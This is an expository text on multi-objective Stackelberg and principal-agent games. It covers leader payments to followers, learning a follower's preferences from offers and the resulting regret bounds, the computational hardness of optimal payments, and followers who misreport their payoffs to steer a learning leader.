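With several objectives, payments can be useful even when one player's gain in each objective is always the other's loss. According to Rădulescu and colleagues, Shapley and Rigby noted in 1959 that such a game may no longer be zero-sum once the players weigh the objectives differently. Suppose the follower can either keep his fruit or hand the leader one apple and one banana. The leader's weights are 0.2 for apples and 0.8 for bananas, and the follower's are the reverse. If he hands over the fruit, he loses 1 and she gains 1. If she promises him 1.25 apples in return, she gives up 0.25 and he gains 1, which exactly offsets his loss. He accepts under the strong convention, and she ends up with one more banana and a quarter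 of an apple less, a net gain of 0.75.

### Paying only out of what she receives

If the leader can give the follower only what she receives, she can't promise 1.25 apples, because she gets only one. Returning that apple lowers her payoff by 0.2 and makes up 0.8 of the follower's loss. She has to make up the other 0.2 in bananas, which are worth only 0.2 each to him, so she must return the whole banana as well. This leaves her with nothing, so the limit removes her entire gain.

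In general, the leader should first give up payoff in the objective where she loses the least for each unit of utility the follower gains. If giving up everything she receives in that objective isn't enough, she should move to the objective with the next smallest loss, and so on. If she gave up payoff in a later objective while she still had some left in an earlier one, she could reduce her loss by shifting part of the transfer to the earlier one. This is the greedy solution to the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with divisible goods, starting with those that have the highest value per unit of weight.

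Srisawad and colleagues' result for this limit has the same form. Some optimal payment uses up everything the leader receives in certain objectives, takes the remainder from one more, and leaves the others untouched. The ratio again determines the order. For example, suppose she receives one unit of each of three fruits:

| | Her weight | His weight | Cost per unit of his utility | Most utility she can give him |
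|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apples** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Bananas** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Cherries** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

To cover a shortfall of 0.9, the leader gives the follower the apple, the banana and half the cherries, which lowers her payoff by 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. If she could give any amount of each fruit, she would give him 1.8 apples and lose 0.36. Under the tighter limit, she gives up more per unit of shortfall as the shortfall grows, and on the last part she can lose more than he gains. If the shortfall is above 1, she can't induce the response.

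The tighter limit makes no difference in the game with Up and Down, because she needs only 0.4 of the first objective and receives at least 1.6. Srisawad and colleagues also found very small differences between the two limits in their random games, which had payoffs between 0 and 1. The tighter limit doesn't make sense for negative payoffs, since a leader who receives −1 in an objective would break the limit even by giving up nothing.

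### How often paying helps

Srisawad and colleagues drew payoffs and weights at random and found that the leader's best plan includes a payment in about 30 to 40 per cent of games with two or three objectives, and in 40 to 50 per cent of games with ten.

The share probably rises because additional objectives make influence cheaper. If the leader can pay any non-negative amount and all weight vectors are equally likely, the probability that r exceeds a number x between 0 and 1 is

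(1 − x)^(D − 1),

where D is the number of objectives. The average value of r is therefore 1/D, or 1/2 with two objectives, 1/3 with three and 1/10 with ten.

Reducing the payoff the leader must give up can increase the share of games in which manipulation benefits her, but only up to a point. When the leader has one action and the follower has two, he already prefers the response she wants in half of the games, so manipulation can benefit her in at most the other half. If she had to give up one unit of payoff for each unit he gained, it would benefit her in only a quarter. A rough calculation that treats the differences between payoffs as normally distributed, with the same spread for both players, gives shares of about 36, 40 and 47 per cent for two, three and ten objectives. These agree well with the reported figures.

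### When an extra unit is worth less

With linear utility, the tenth apple is worth as much as the first. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas function instead, which raises each amount to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

u = x_1^(w_1) × x_2^(w_2) × …

With two goods and equal weights, this is the square root of the product of the two quantities. Four apples and four bananas are worth 4, while eight apples and no bananas are worth 0.

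The leader may now do best to transfer payoff in several objectives at once. Suppose both players weight apples and bananas equally, the leader receives four of each, and the follower receives one of each and needs a utility of 2 to comply. If she gives him one apple and one banana, she keeps three of each, worth 3. Giving him three apples would also be enough, but it would leave her with one apple and four bananas, worth 2.

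The leader can also influence the follower with little loss of utility when both have the same tastes. Suppose the leader receives four apples and one banana, and the follower one apple and four bananas, so that each has a utility of 2. She can raise his utility to 2.5 by giving him about 0.56 apples, which lowers hers by only 0.15. When she gives him a small amount of objective d, the utility she loses relative to what he gains now depends on the ratio of her weight to his multiplied by the ratio of his amount to hers. She should therefore give him things that she has plenty of and he has little of.

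When both players have Cobb-Douglas utility, the leader can find the best trade-off efficiently by taking logarithms of both utilities and solving a convex optimisation problem for each pair of actions. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* warns that players whose utilities aren't additive can only approximate the best trade-off, which is too pessimistic for this case.

Srisawad and colleagues also tested a leader who wrongly assumes that the follower's utility is linear. In repeated random games where both players had Cobb-Douglas utility, her total shortfall against the best possible offers was only slightly larger than that of a leader who used the right function. These games had two objectives and two actions per player, so the mistake may matter more in larger games.

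### Valuing averages or averaging values

When payoffs vary from round to round, a player can apply its utility function to each round's payoff and average the results, or apply it once to the average payoff. Rădulescu and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent when utility is linear.

When the utility function isn't linear, the average utility of several outcomes can differ from the utility of their average. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commuter whose utility is speed multiplied by comfort. One day's trip gives (0, 2) and the next day's gives (2, 0). Both trips are worth 0 if each matters by itself, but if only their average of (1, 1) matters, the utility is 1.

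A follower who evaluates his average payoffs across rounds may prefer a mixture of responses to any single one, which raises his guaranteed payoff. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a player who can choose (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) or (1, 0), where each pair gives the amounts of two objectives. His utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. If he evaluates each round separately, he chooses (0.4, 0.4), which is worth 1.26, and a leader could get him to choose (0, 1) by adding 0.07 of the first objective to it. If he evaluates averages, he can get (0.5, 0.5) by alternating between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is worth 1.41, and the leader would have to add at least 0.17.

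He may also mix the response she pays for with one she doesn't. In a game from Rădulescu and colleagues, both players always receive the same vector. The leader's utility is the sum of the squares of the two amounts, so she likes unbalanced payoffs. The follower's is their product, so he likes balanced ones. If she commits to Left, he faces these options:

| His response | Vector for each player | Her utility | His utility |
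|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | (4, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| **Middle** | (3, 1) | 10 | 3 |
| **Right** | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |

Without a payment, the follower plays Right. If he values each round separately, the leader can promise him 1/3 of the second objective for playing Middle. That gives him (3, 4/3), worth 4 to him, and leaves her with (3, 2/3), worth 9.44 to her.

If the follower values averages, the same promise isn't enough. He can play Middle and Right half the time each and get an average of (2.5, 1.67), worth 4.17. To make him play Middle every time, the leader has to promise 1/2 of the second objective. She then keeps 9.25, and he gets 4.5. With linear utility, the smallest sufficient promise gave him exactly his guaranteed payoff, but here he gets 0.5 more than that.

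If the two players chose simultaneously and both valued averages, this game would have no Nash equilibrium. The leader could gain by unbalancing any balanced average, and the follower could gain by correcting any imbalance. The leader's commitment to Left ends this cycle because she can't react to the follower's choice.

A leader who values average payoffs may also gain by varying her own action, even if the follower sees each action before he responds. Varying it in this way never helps her when her utility is linear. For someone with the commuter's utility, alternating between (0, 2) and (2, 0) is worth more than always getting either one.

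## Learning the follower's preferences from offers

The leader needed to know the follower's weights to pick the best payment in the previous section. Suppose she knows the payoff vector he gets from every outcome but not how much he cares about each objective. She can learn this from his answers to her offers. For example, if he gives up something he likes for a few apples, apples must matter to him.

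The players repeat the game, and the follower is myopic, so in each round he accepts any offer at least as good for him as his best response without one. The leader's regret is how much less she earns in total than if she had known his weights and made the best offer every round. She can lose payoff when he refuses an offer, but if she stops experimenting too early, she may give up more than she needs to in every later round. Srisawad and colleagues studied this trade-off for players with linear utility.

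### Halving the range of possible weights

In the game with Up and Down from the previous section, the follower gets (1, 1) from Left and (0.8, 0.2) from Right, whichever row the leader plays. Let v be his weight on the first objective, so that his weight on the second is 1 − v. If she offers him c of the first objective for playing Right, Right is worth v(0.8 + c) + 0.2(1 − v) to him, while Left is worth 1. He accepts if

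v ≥ 0.8 / (0.6 + c).

At the start, v could be anything from 0 to 1. An offer of c = 1 tests whether it is at least 0.5. The leader can then test the middle of whatever range remains:

| Offer | He accepts if v is at least | His answer | Remaining range for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.467 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.314 | 0.875 | No | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.385 | 0.8125 | No | 0.75 to 0.8125 |

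The follower's true weight is 0.8, so the minimum payment is 0.4. After four offers, the leader knows that the minimum payment lies between 0.385 and 0.467. Each answer halves the range of possible weights, which would be less than 0.001 wide after ten offers. With more objectives, the possible weight vectors form a region instead of a range, and each offer divides the region into the weights at which the follower would accept and those at which he would refuse.

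However, the last two offers lowered the leader's payoff because the follower refused them. Suppose she committed to Down in all four rounds. The best offer would have earned her 1.4 each time. She got 1.16 and 1.37 in the first two rounds, when he accepted, but only 0.1 in each of the last two, so the refusals added 2.6 to her regret. If she had repeated the offer of 0.467 from the third round on, she would have lost less than 0.03 per round compared with the best offer, or about 1 over the rest of a 40-round game.

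She could also have made the two risky offers with Up. The follower's payoffs are the same in both rows, so he would have given the same answers, but each refusal would have left her with 1 instead of 0.1.

### Offers that reveal nothing

If the leader promises 0.2 of the first objective and 0.8 of the second for Right, the follower gets (1, 1), the same as Left gives him. Under the strong convention he accepts regardless of his weights, so she learns nothing about them. Srisawad and colleagues call this playing safe. If she instead promises only 0.1 of the first objective, Right gives him less of both objectives than Left, and any follower would refuse.

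They call an offer informative if it gives the follower more of at least one objective than his unpaid best response does and less of at least one other, so that his answer depends on his weights. This definition doesn't account for what the leader has already learned. After the four offers above, an offer of 0.5 of the first objective still counts as informative, although she knows he would accept it.

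The leader can also learn from the choices the follower makes when she offers him nothing, because they show which of the available payoff vectors he prefers. In this game she learns nothing from them, since Left gives him more of both objectives than Right. In other games, she may not know his best response to each of her actions when she makes no offer. She could try every action once to find out, but she would lose payoff if most of them earn her little. Srisawad and colleagues instead have her predict that he will respond to each action with the choice that would be best for him under the largest share of the weights that are still possible.

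### What an offer is worth

Suppose the leader is considering one of her actions and an offer for one of his responses. Let V be what she keeps if he accepts, U her payoff if he refuses and plays his unpaid best response, and p the probability that he accepts. A short-sighted leader makes the offer with the highest expected utility in the current round:

EU = pV + (1 − p)U.

If he accepts, though, she can repeat the offer for the rest of the game. If he refuses, she can go back to the best arrangement that she already knows will work. Let V* be her payoff from that arrangement and n the number of rounds left after this one. The long-term expected utility of the offer is then

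longEU = p(n + 1)V + (1 − p)(U + nV*).

A leader who uses this second formula takes more risks, because a refusal hurts her in one round, while an acceptance can benefit her in all the remaining ones. The formula still leaves out part of an offer's value, because it assumes that she will stop experimenting after this round and does not count what she learns from a refusal.

Both formulas require an estimate of p. Srisawad and colleagues propose three:

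- The leader treats all the remaining weights as equally likely, and p is the share of them at which the follower would accept.
- She draws one of the remaining weight vectors at random, calculates the minimum payment for a follower with those weights, and assumes that p is 1/2.
- She does the same with the weight vector at the centre of the remaining region. With two objectives this is the midpoint of the range, as in the example above.

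With a random or central weight vector, she proceeds as follows in each round:

1. Pick the weight vector.
2. For every pair of actions, calculate the minimum payment for a follower with these weights.
3. Find the pair with the highest longEU.
4. If this value is below (n + 1)V*, repeat the best arrangement so far. Otherwise make the new offer.
5. Observe the follower's choice, discard all the weight vectors that contradict it, and update V* if the new offer has worked.

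A leader who uses all the remaining weights replaces the first three steps with a search over every pair of actions and every possible payment.

If the leader uses the central weight and decides against a new offer, she learns nothing, so the centre doesn't move and she would make the same decision in the next round. To avoid getting stuck, she then draws weights at random until she makes a new offer.

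Using all the weights takes far more computing than using a single weight vector, because the leader has to find the share of the region in which the follower would accept each offer she considers. With more than two objectives, Srisawad and colleagues estimated these shares by random sampling. They suggest saving time by ignoring actions that are unlikely to improve on the current best. With a single weight vector, the leader needs only one minimum payment for each pair of actions, or 100 per round if both players have ten actions.

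### Two games of 40 rounds

Srisawad and colleagues designed the game with Up and Down to test whether a long-term leader would take more risk. The long-term leader did take more risk, but the short-sighted leader that used all the remaining weights ended with the lowest regret.

According to the formulas, the short-sighted leader does best in the first round by playing Up and offering about 0.50 of the first objective. She expects to earn 1.04, because she would still get 1 if the follower refused. With Down, no offer would earn her more than 1 on average. When the follower accepts, she learns that the same offer will also work with Down, so she switches to Down and keeps about 1.36 in every later round.

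The long-term leader starts with Down. She offers 0.68 and then 0.44, and the follower accepts both. In the third round she offers 0.35, he refuses, and she gets 0.1. She soon stops experimenting and settles at about 0.43, closer to the minimum of 0.4 than the short-sighted leader got. Even so, her regret over the 40 rounds is higher, at about 1.9 compared with 1.7 for the short-sighted leader, and the one refusal accounts for 1.3 of it.

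Both leaders were lucky that their first offers succeeded. The short-sighted leader had estimated a 27 per cent chance of success, and the long-term leader 38 per cent. One game against one follower can't show which formula is better in general.

The second designed game has these payoff vectors, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | (1, 1); (1, 1) | (1.3, 1.3); (0.9, 0.9) |
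| **Down** | (0.1, 0.1); (1, 1) | (2, 2); (0.5, 0.5) |

The leader's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and the follower's are 0.8 and 0.2. The leader's best plan is to play Down and give the follower 0.625 of the first objective if he plays Right, which leaves her with 1.625. If she plays safe and gives him 0.5 of each objective instead, she keeps 1.5.

The short-sighted leader makes the safe offer, which is certain to give her 1.5. With all weights equally likely, her best offer in a single objective is worth only about 1.12 in the first round. She learns nothing from the safe offer, so she faces the same choice in the next round and makes the same offer again. She loses 0.125 per round this way, or 5 over the whole game. The long-term leader weighs the loss from a refusal against what she could save in all the later rounds, so she experiments. With all the remaining weights taken into account, she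 had the lowest regret in this game.

### Offers that converge, and refusals that continue

Srisawad and colleagues proved that the long-term leader's offers converge to the best offer if the game never ends. Their two theorems assume that paying helps her, that she can pay any non-negative amount, that she knows the follower's unpaid best response to each of her actions, and that both players have linear utility with a positive weight on every objective. One theorem covers a leader who uses all the remaining weights, but only with two objectives. The other covers random and central weights with any number of objectives.

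With unlimited rounds ahead, the current round hardly matters, and the offer with the highest longEU is the one that maximises

p(V − V*),

the chance of an improvement times its size. Engineers use a similar rule, called expected improvement, to search for the best design when each trial is expensive.

In the game with Up and Down, let m be the highest offer of the first objective that the leader knows to be too low, and M the offer at which she would keep only V*. If she plays Down and offers c, the improvement is proportional to M − c, and p is proportional to (c − m)/(0.6 + c). The product of the two is largest when

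0.6 + c = √((0.6 + m)(0.6 + M)).

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of 0.6 + m and 0.6 + M, which is never above their ordinary average, so she offers slightly less than the midpoint between m and M. In other games, the follower's payoffs determine a different constant in place of 0.6.

At the start m is 0.2, because no follower would accept less, and M is 1.4, because giving him that much would leave her with only 1 from Down, which she can get from Up without giving him anything. Her first two offers are 0.665 and 0.406, and he accepts both. M falls to each offer he accepts, and m rises to each offer he refuses. The minimum payment always lies between m and M, and the gap between them shrinks towards zero, so her offers converge to that payment.

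After 0.406 she would offer 0.297, 0.350, 0.378, 0.392 and 0.399, and he would refuse all five. Each refusal would lower her payoff by 1.3. He would then accept 0.402, which raises her payoff by less than 0.002 per round compared with 0.406. An offer just below the minimum he accepts is close to the best offer, but she earns far less from it because he refuses it.

When the number of rounds is limited, the leader under longEU stops experimenting once the possible savings no longer justify the risk. Srisawad and colleagues found in tests that the long-term leader's regret seemed to grow sublinearly, or more slowly than the number of rounds, but they did not prove it. If it does, her average regret per round tends to zero.

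The proof for random weights relies on the leader eventually drawing a useful weight vector, since every payment between the two bounds is the minimum payment for some possible follower. Drawing one can take a long time if only a narrow range of payments would satisfy the follower and still benefit the leader.

### Results in random games

Srisawad and colleagues also compared the methods in 10,000 random games with two objectives and 1,000 with three. The long-term leader who used all the remaining weights had the lowest average regret in both short and long games. Central weights gave lower regret than random ones, and the long-term leader also did better than the short-sighted one when both used central weights.

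Some of the short-sighted leader's losses came from games where she should have offered nothing. She mispredicted what the follower would do without an offer, and kept giving up payoff for an action he would have taken anyway. He accepted every time, so she never noticed. The long-term leader kept trying smaller offers until she offered nothing. The short-sighted leader also did worse when the players had many actions, because she explored too little to find the right pair of actions. The ranking was much the same with ten objectives.

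In the previous section's Cobb-Douglas games, wrongly assuming that the follower's utility was linear did the leader little harm. This may be because she can repeat an offer he has accepted even if she is wrong about why he accepted it.

If the follower mistakenly refuses even one offer that he should have accepted, the leader discards his true weights for good. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, treat the follower's choices as partly random. Their leader is a regulator who might, for example, subsidise public transport, and a larger subsidy only makes the follower more likely to use it. The regulator looks for the type of follower that best explains all his past choices, so one odd choice doesn't rule out the right type.

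### Finding the payment for each action

When a leader pays a follower to take an action, economists call the leader the principal and the follower the agent. In *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024), there is only one objective, but the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs. Her own payoffs vary randomly from round to round, and she doesn't know their averages either. Choosing repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs is called a bandit problem.

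In Scheid and colleagues' method, the leader first uses bisection to find the minimum payment that gets the follower to choose each action. If the game has T rounds and the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the minimum payments also lie between 0 and 1, and she learns each to within 1/T in about log₂ T rounds. With 10,000 rounds and five actions, this takes 14 rounds per action, or 70 in total. In the remaining rounds, she uses an ordinary bandit method to find the action that leaves her with the most after paying. She adds 1/T to each estimated minimum payment to avoid ties, so in these rounds she overpays by at most 2/T per round and 2 in total.

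For K actions, her regret grows no faster than √(KT log T), up to a constant factor. In any particular game it eventually grows only with log T, though it can be large if the best two actions are almost equally good for her. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds and five actions, she did nearly as well as a leader who knew the minimum payments from the start. The best action was worth 0.88 to her and 0.73 to him, while his favourite was worth 0.99 to him. She therefore had to pay him 0.26 to take the best action, which left her with 0.62.

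A leader who knows her own payoffs could skip the second stage. The same approach would give her a proven guarantee in the two-objective games above, under the conditions of the convergence theorems. She could halve the range of weights about log₂ T times and then offer enough for every remaining weight. Each of the first rounds would add at most a fixed amount to her regret, and each later round would add an amount proportional to 1/T, so her total regret would grow only with log T.

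Scheid and colleagues also consider actions with d features. The follower gives each feature a fixed weight, which the leader doesn't know. These features resemble the objectives in a payoff vector, except that the leader pays in a single currency and the available actions change from round to round. To make the follower compare two particular actions, the leader promises a large payment for either, slightly larger for one than the other, so that the follower ignores all other actions.

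The changing actions make the search harder, because an answer can halve the region of possible weights without narrowing it in the direction that matters for the next choice. For d features and T rounds, Scheid and colleagues use a method that needs at most 192d log(dT) search rounds and guarantees regret of order d√T log T. With two features and 10,000 rounds, the search limit is about 3,800 rounds. In a 40-round game, the limit is far longer than the game itself, so the guarantee is of no use. They did not test this version because the calculations are hard to program.

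### When the leader meets different followers

An online shop may offer the same discount to many customers with different tastes. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (Liu, Maiti and colleagues, 2025) studies a leader who meets a follower of unknown type in each round. The types may arrive in the worst possible order for her. If she doesn't know how they respond to payments, no method can guarantee that her average loss tends to zero.

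They prove this with a game like the following, where 40 per cent of followers are of the first type and 60 per cent of the second:

| Follower's action | Leader's payoff | First type's payoff | Second type's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **C** | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Without payments, the first type plays C and the second plays B, which gives the leader 0.3 on average. If she offers exactly 0.7 for A, both types are indifferent. In this game, the first type chooses A and the second stays with B, so she averages 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.42. She gets 0.3 if she offers any less, and less than 0.3 if she offers any more, because the second type then switches to A as well.

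The amount she needs could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.71, and she can't identify it exactly from a limited number of answers. A leader with one follower can add a small margin at little cost, but here the margin attracts followers she would rather not pay. The example depends on both types being indifferent at exactly the same payment and breaking the tie differently.

The leader can do better if she knows how each type responds but not which type she will meet. Liu and colleagues give a method for this case whose regret grows with √T. If she doesn't know the responses, but each type's choices change gradually as the payment rises, her regret grows with T^(2/3). Gradual responses help because a small error in the payment then changes followers' choices only slightly.

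### Learning to set a price

The leader can also learn the preferences of followers who choose quantities, such as how much electricity to use. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), there are several followers, whose costs depend on each other's choices and who play a Nash equilibrium. The leader sets a price for each follower, which is a reward or a tax per unit of his action. If she knew how the followers' costs change with their actions, she could choose prices that lead them to her target. She models these changes as polynomials and estimates the unknown coefficients from the followers' responses.

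Prices, like offers, can be uninformative. A follower who is already using as much electricity as he can may not react to a slightly higher reward. The leader therefore learns only from responses in which every follower's action is strictly between his lower and upper limits.

She announces the prices that look best under her current estimates, and tests random prices only when the information she has gathered falls below a threshold. The threshold rises slowly enough for tests to become rare. Vasileiou and colleagues proved that the sum of her squared shortfalls then grows no faster than √T log T. Because squaring makes small shortfalls count for less, this guarantees only that her total loss grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), which is still sublinear. If the followers' responses are noisy, the usual estimates are biased. She can correct this without changing the growth rates by announcing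 each test price three times and comparing the responses.

A leader can learn a single follower's preferences faster if they depend on only one unknown number. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, consider a leader who uses a straight-line rule, like those in the section on reverse Stackelberg games, and sees the follower's action with some noise. If the follower is myopic, the leader's regret grows only with log T, an improvement on an earlier result of √T for the same game. They also prove that no other way of estimating the number from the follower's past actions would make her regret grow more slowly.

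In that game, an error in the leader's estimate reduces her payoff by an amount proportional to the square of the error. After t noisy observations, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t, so her losses over T rounds add up to about log T. A leader who makes offers for separate actions doesn't have this advantage, because she can lose the whole deal by slightly underestimating the required payment.

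### Learning without payments

A leader who can't offer payments has to learn the follower's preferences by varying her mixed strategy. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies a leader who meets a follower of a randomly drawn type in each round and knows nothing about any type's payoffs. If she sees only the followers' actions, her regret can reach the order of 2^(2B), where B is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff, so with 32-bit payoffs it can reach the order of 2^64.

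The proof uses games in which only a tiny range of mixtures makes every type play the one action that benefits the leader. All mixtures outside this range lead to the same responses, so she can't use those responses to locate it. With a single follower, a leader who can pay avoids this search. If the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, she can get any response from him by paying slightly more than 1, and can then gradually lower the payment.

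Without payments, the leader needs more information. If she learns the follower's type after each round, an algorithm by Bollini and colleagues can keep her regret to about √T. She first finds the types that occur often enough to matter and learns how they respond to different mixtures. She then rules out clearly poor mixtures and repeats the process with a stricter standard.

Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, assume that the leader knows every type's payoffs but not how often each type occurs. Her regret then grows roughly as √T, even if she has several followers and sees only their actions. The constant in front of √T grows exponentially with either the number of her actions or the number of followers. If she also sees the followers' types, extra followers add little to her regret.

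The table leaves out these constants and any logarithmic factors that multiply a power of T.

| | What the leader has to learn | What she sees | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheid and colleagues | The follower's payoffs and her own averages | His action and her payoff | √T |
| Liu and colleagues, known responses | Which types she meets | The action | √T |
| Liu and colleagues, gradual responses | How the types respond | The action | T^(2/3) |
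| Liu and colleagues, sudden responses | How the types respond | The action | T |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | How the followers' costs change | Their actions | √T, for squared shortfalls |
| Güçlü and colleagues | One number | The action, with noise | log T |
| Bollini and colleagues | The types' payoffs and frequencies | The action and the type | √T |
| Personnat and colleagues | The types' frequencies | The actions, with or without the types | √T |

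The rates can't be used to rank the methods, because the leaders start with different knowledge and the shortfalls are not all measured the same way. The rates also depend on the follower answering each offer as if it were the last. In the game that Güçlü and colleagues studied, the leader's regret can grow as fast as T once the follower is willing to give up enough payoff to mislead her.

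## Followers who gain from hiding their preferences

The methods for learning a follower's preferences assume he answers every offer honestly. But a customer has a reason to hide the smallest discount he will accept if he knows the travel agent is looking for it.

A customer can gain even from a single offer. Suppose half of the agent's customers need a 30-dollar discount to fly Air India instead of Ryan Air, the other half need 60, and she can't tell them apart. If she offers everyone 30, half of them accept, and she earns 70 dollars on each of those and 5 on each of the rest, an average of 37.50. If she offers 60, they all accept and she earns 40 on each. She therefore offers 60, and a customer who would have accepted 30 gets 30 dollars more than he needed. Economists call this gain an information rent, because he gets it only when she doesn't know his preferences.

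If a share s of the customers need only 30, she prefers the lower offer when

70s + 5(1 − s) > 40,

which means that s must be above 35/65, or about 54 per cent.

The agent loses in both cases because she cannot tell the customers apart, but customers gain only when the two types are equally common. She then earns an average of 40 instead of 55, and the 15 she loses all goes to customers who need 30. If 60 per cent of customers need 30, she offers 30 and earns an average of 44 instead of 58. No customer gains the 14 she loses, because those who need 60 fly Ryan Air, although sending them on Air India would have raised the joint payoff by 35 each time.

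### Why the best payments are hard to find

A leader who knows the follower's preferences never needs to promise a payment for more than one action, but she may want to if the follower could be one of several types. The original customer needed a 50-dollar discount to fly US Airways, which pays the agent the same commission as Air India. Suppose the customers who need 60 dollars off Air India need only 40 off US Airways. The agent can then offer 30 off Air India and 40 off US Airways. The original type flies Air India, the other type flies US Airways, and the agent earns 65 dollars on average instead of 40.

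The promises can also interfere with each other. If the second type needed a discount of 55 to choose US Airways, the first type would gain 5 by taking that discount too. To keep him on Air India, she would have to raise the discount there to 35, and her average would fall to 55. With many types and actions, any change to one payment may cause some followers to switch actions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that finding the best payments is at least as hard as a known pricing problem, in which a seller posts a price for each of several items to maximize her revenue from a buyer who wants only one. She knows how likely each possible list of his values is, but not which list is his. He buys the item whose value to him exceeds its price by the most, or nothing if every item is priced above its value to him.

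The seller's pricing problem can be turned into a game in which the leader, who plays the seller, has a single action. Each item becomes an action for the follower, who plays the buyer, and each list of values becomes a follower type. When he chooses an item, she gets a very large amount Z, and he gets his value for the item minus Z. A promise to pay him Z − r for choosing it then works like a price of r. For example, if Z is 100 and he values an item at 20, he gets −80 before any payment. If she promises him 88, he ends up with 8 and she keeps 12, as if he had bought the item for 12. Any method that found the leader's best payments would therefore also find the seller's best prices.

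Being able to make payments leaves the leader better off, but it also makes her problem harder to solve. Without payments, a leader who commits to a single action can work out how each type would respond to each of her actions in turn.

A theorem by Briest supplies the hardness of the pricing problem. It covers the special case in which each buyer has one budget and values every item at either that budget or nothing. Even there, no efficient method can always come within a certain factor of the best revenue, and this factor grows with the number of items. The theorem depends on the assumption that

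NP ⊄ ⋂_{δ>0} BPTIME(2^{O(n^δ)}).

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. BPTIME(t) is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in time t with a bounded chance of error. The assumption is that for at least one problem in NP, there is some δ > 0 such that no such algorithm solves it in time 2^{O(n^δ)}, where n is the length of the input. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that many researchers believe the general pricing problem is NP-hard without this assumption.

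In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be made true, grows like 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of n. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives the exponent as proportional to n log log n / √(log n). Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, extended similar savings from 3-SAT to nondeterministic computation in general.

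These results don't refute the pricing assumption. Refuting it would require reducing the exponent to n^δ for every positive δ, including √n and n^0.01. Dividing n by √(log n) is far too small a reduction. When n is 2^100, it divides the exponent by only 10, while replacing n by √n would divide it by 2^50. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that 3-SAT has no algorithm with an exponent of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. If this also holds for randomised algorithms, the pricing assumption follows.

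The leader's problem is easier when the private information is her own. If she knows her type when she commits, the follower's uncertainty about it doesn't matter, because he responds only to her commitment. If she has to plan for all her possible types in advance, she can find the best mixture for each type by solving one linear program per follower action. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of her problem becomes NP-hard only when each type must play a single action.

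### Pretending to have other payoffs

If the agent asked her customers how large a discount they need, those who need 30 would say 60. If a leader watches the follower's behavior instead, the follower can mislead her in the same way by consistently acting as if his payoffs were different.

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, studied how much a follower can gain like this when the leader can't pay him. One version of their example is:

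| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

The leader gets a positive payoff only from (Up, Left). If she plays Up with probability x, the follower gets 1 − x from Left and 0.1 from Right. She therefore plays Up with probability 0.9, the highest probability at which he still chooses Left, and gets 0.9 while he gets 0.1.

Now suppose he behaves as if Right were worth 0.99 to him. He then chooses Left only if she plays Up with a probability of at most 0.01. Once she learns this, she does best to play Up with probability 0.01, which gives her 0.01 and him 0.99. As the true value of Right to him approaches zero, the ratio of his payoff from pretending to his payoff from acting on his true preferences grows without limit.

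The leader's maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does, limits what he can achieve by hiding his preferences. Birmpas and colleagues proved that he can bring about any combination of a leader mixture and his response that gives her at least this value. He can't push her lower, because she could switch to the mixture that guarantees it. In the example her maximin value is 0, since he can always play Right, so he can bring about any outcome.

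He can reach all the others by picking the mixture he wants her to play and answering any other mixture with whatever response hurts her most, so that she has no reason to choose another. But there may be no payoffs that make all these answers best responses, and a leader who checked them for consistency could catch him. Birmpas and colleagues showed that he can avoid this risk, because for every outcome that satisfies the condition, he can efficiently compute false payoffs that lead her to it. If these payoffs give her several equally good commitments, he can adjust them to leave only one, at an arbitrarily small loss to himself.

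The leader therefore loses the advantage of moving first. If the follower is honest, she can choose the outcome she likes best among those in which he is best responding, but a follower who lies this well chooses the outcome himself, and she is guaranteed only her maximin value.

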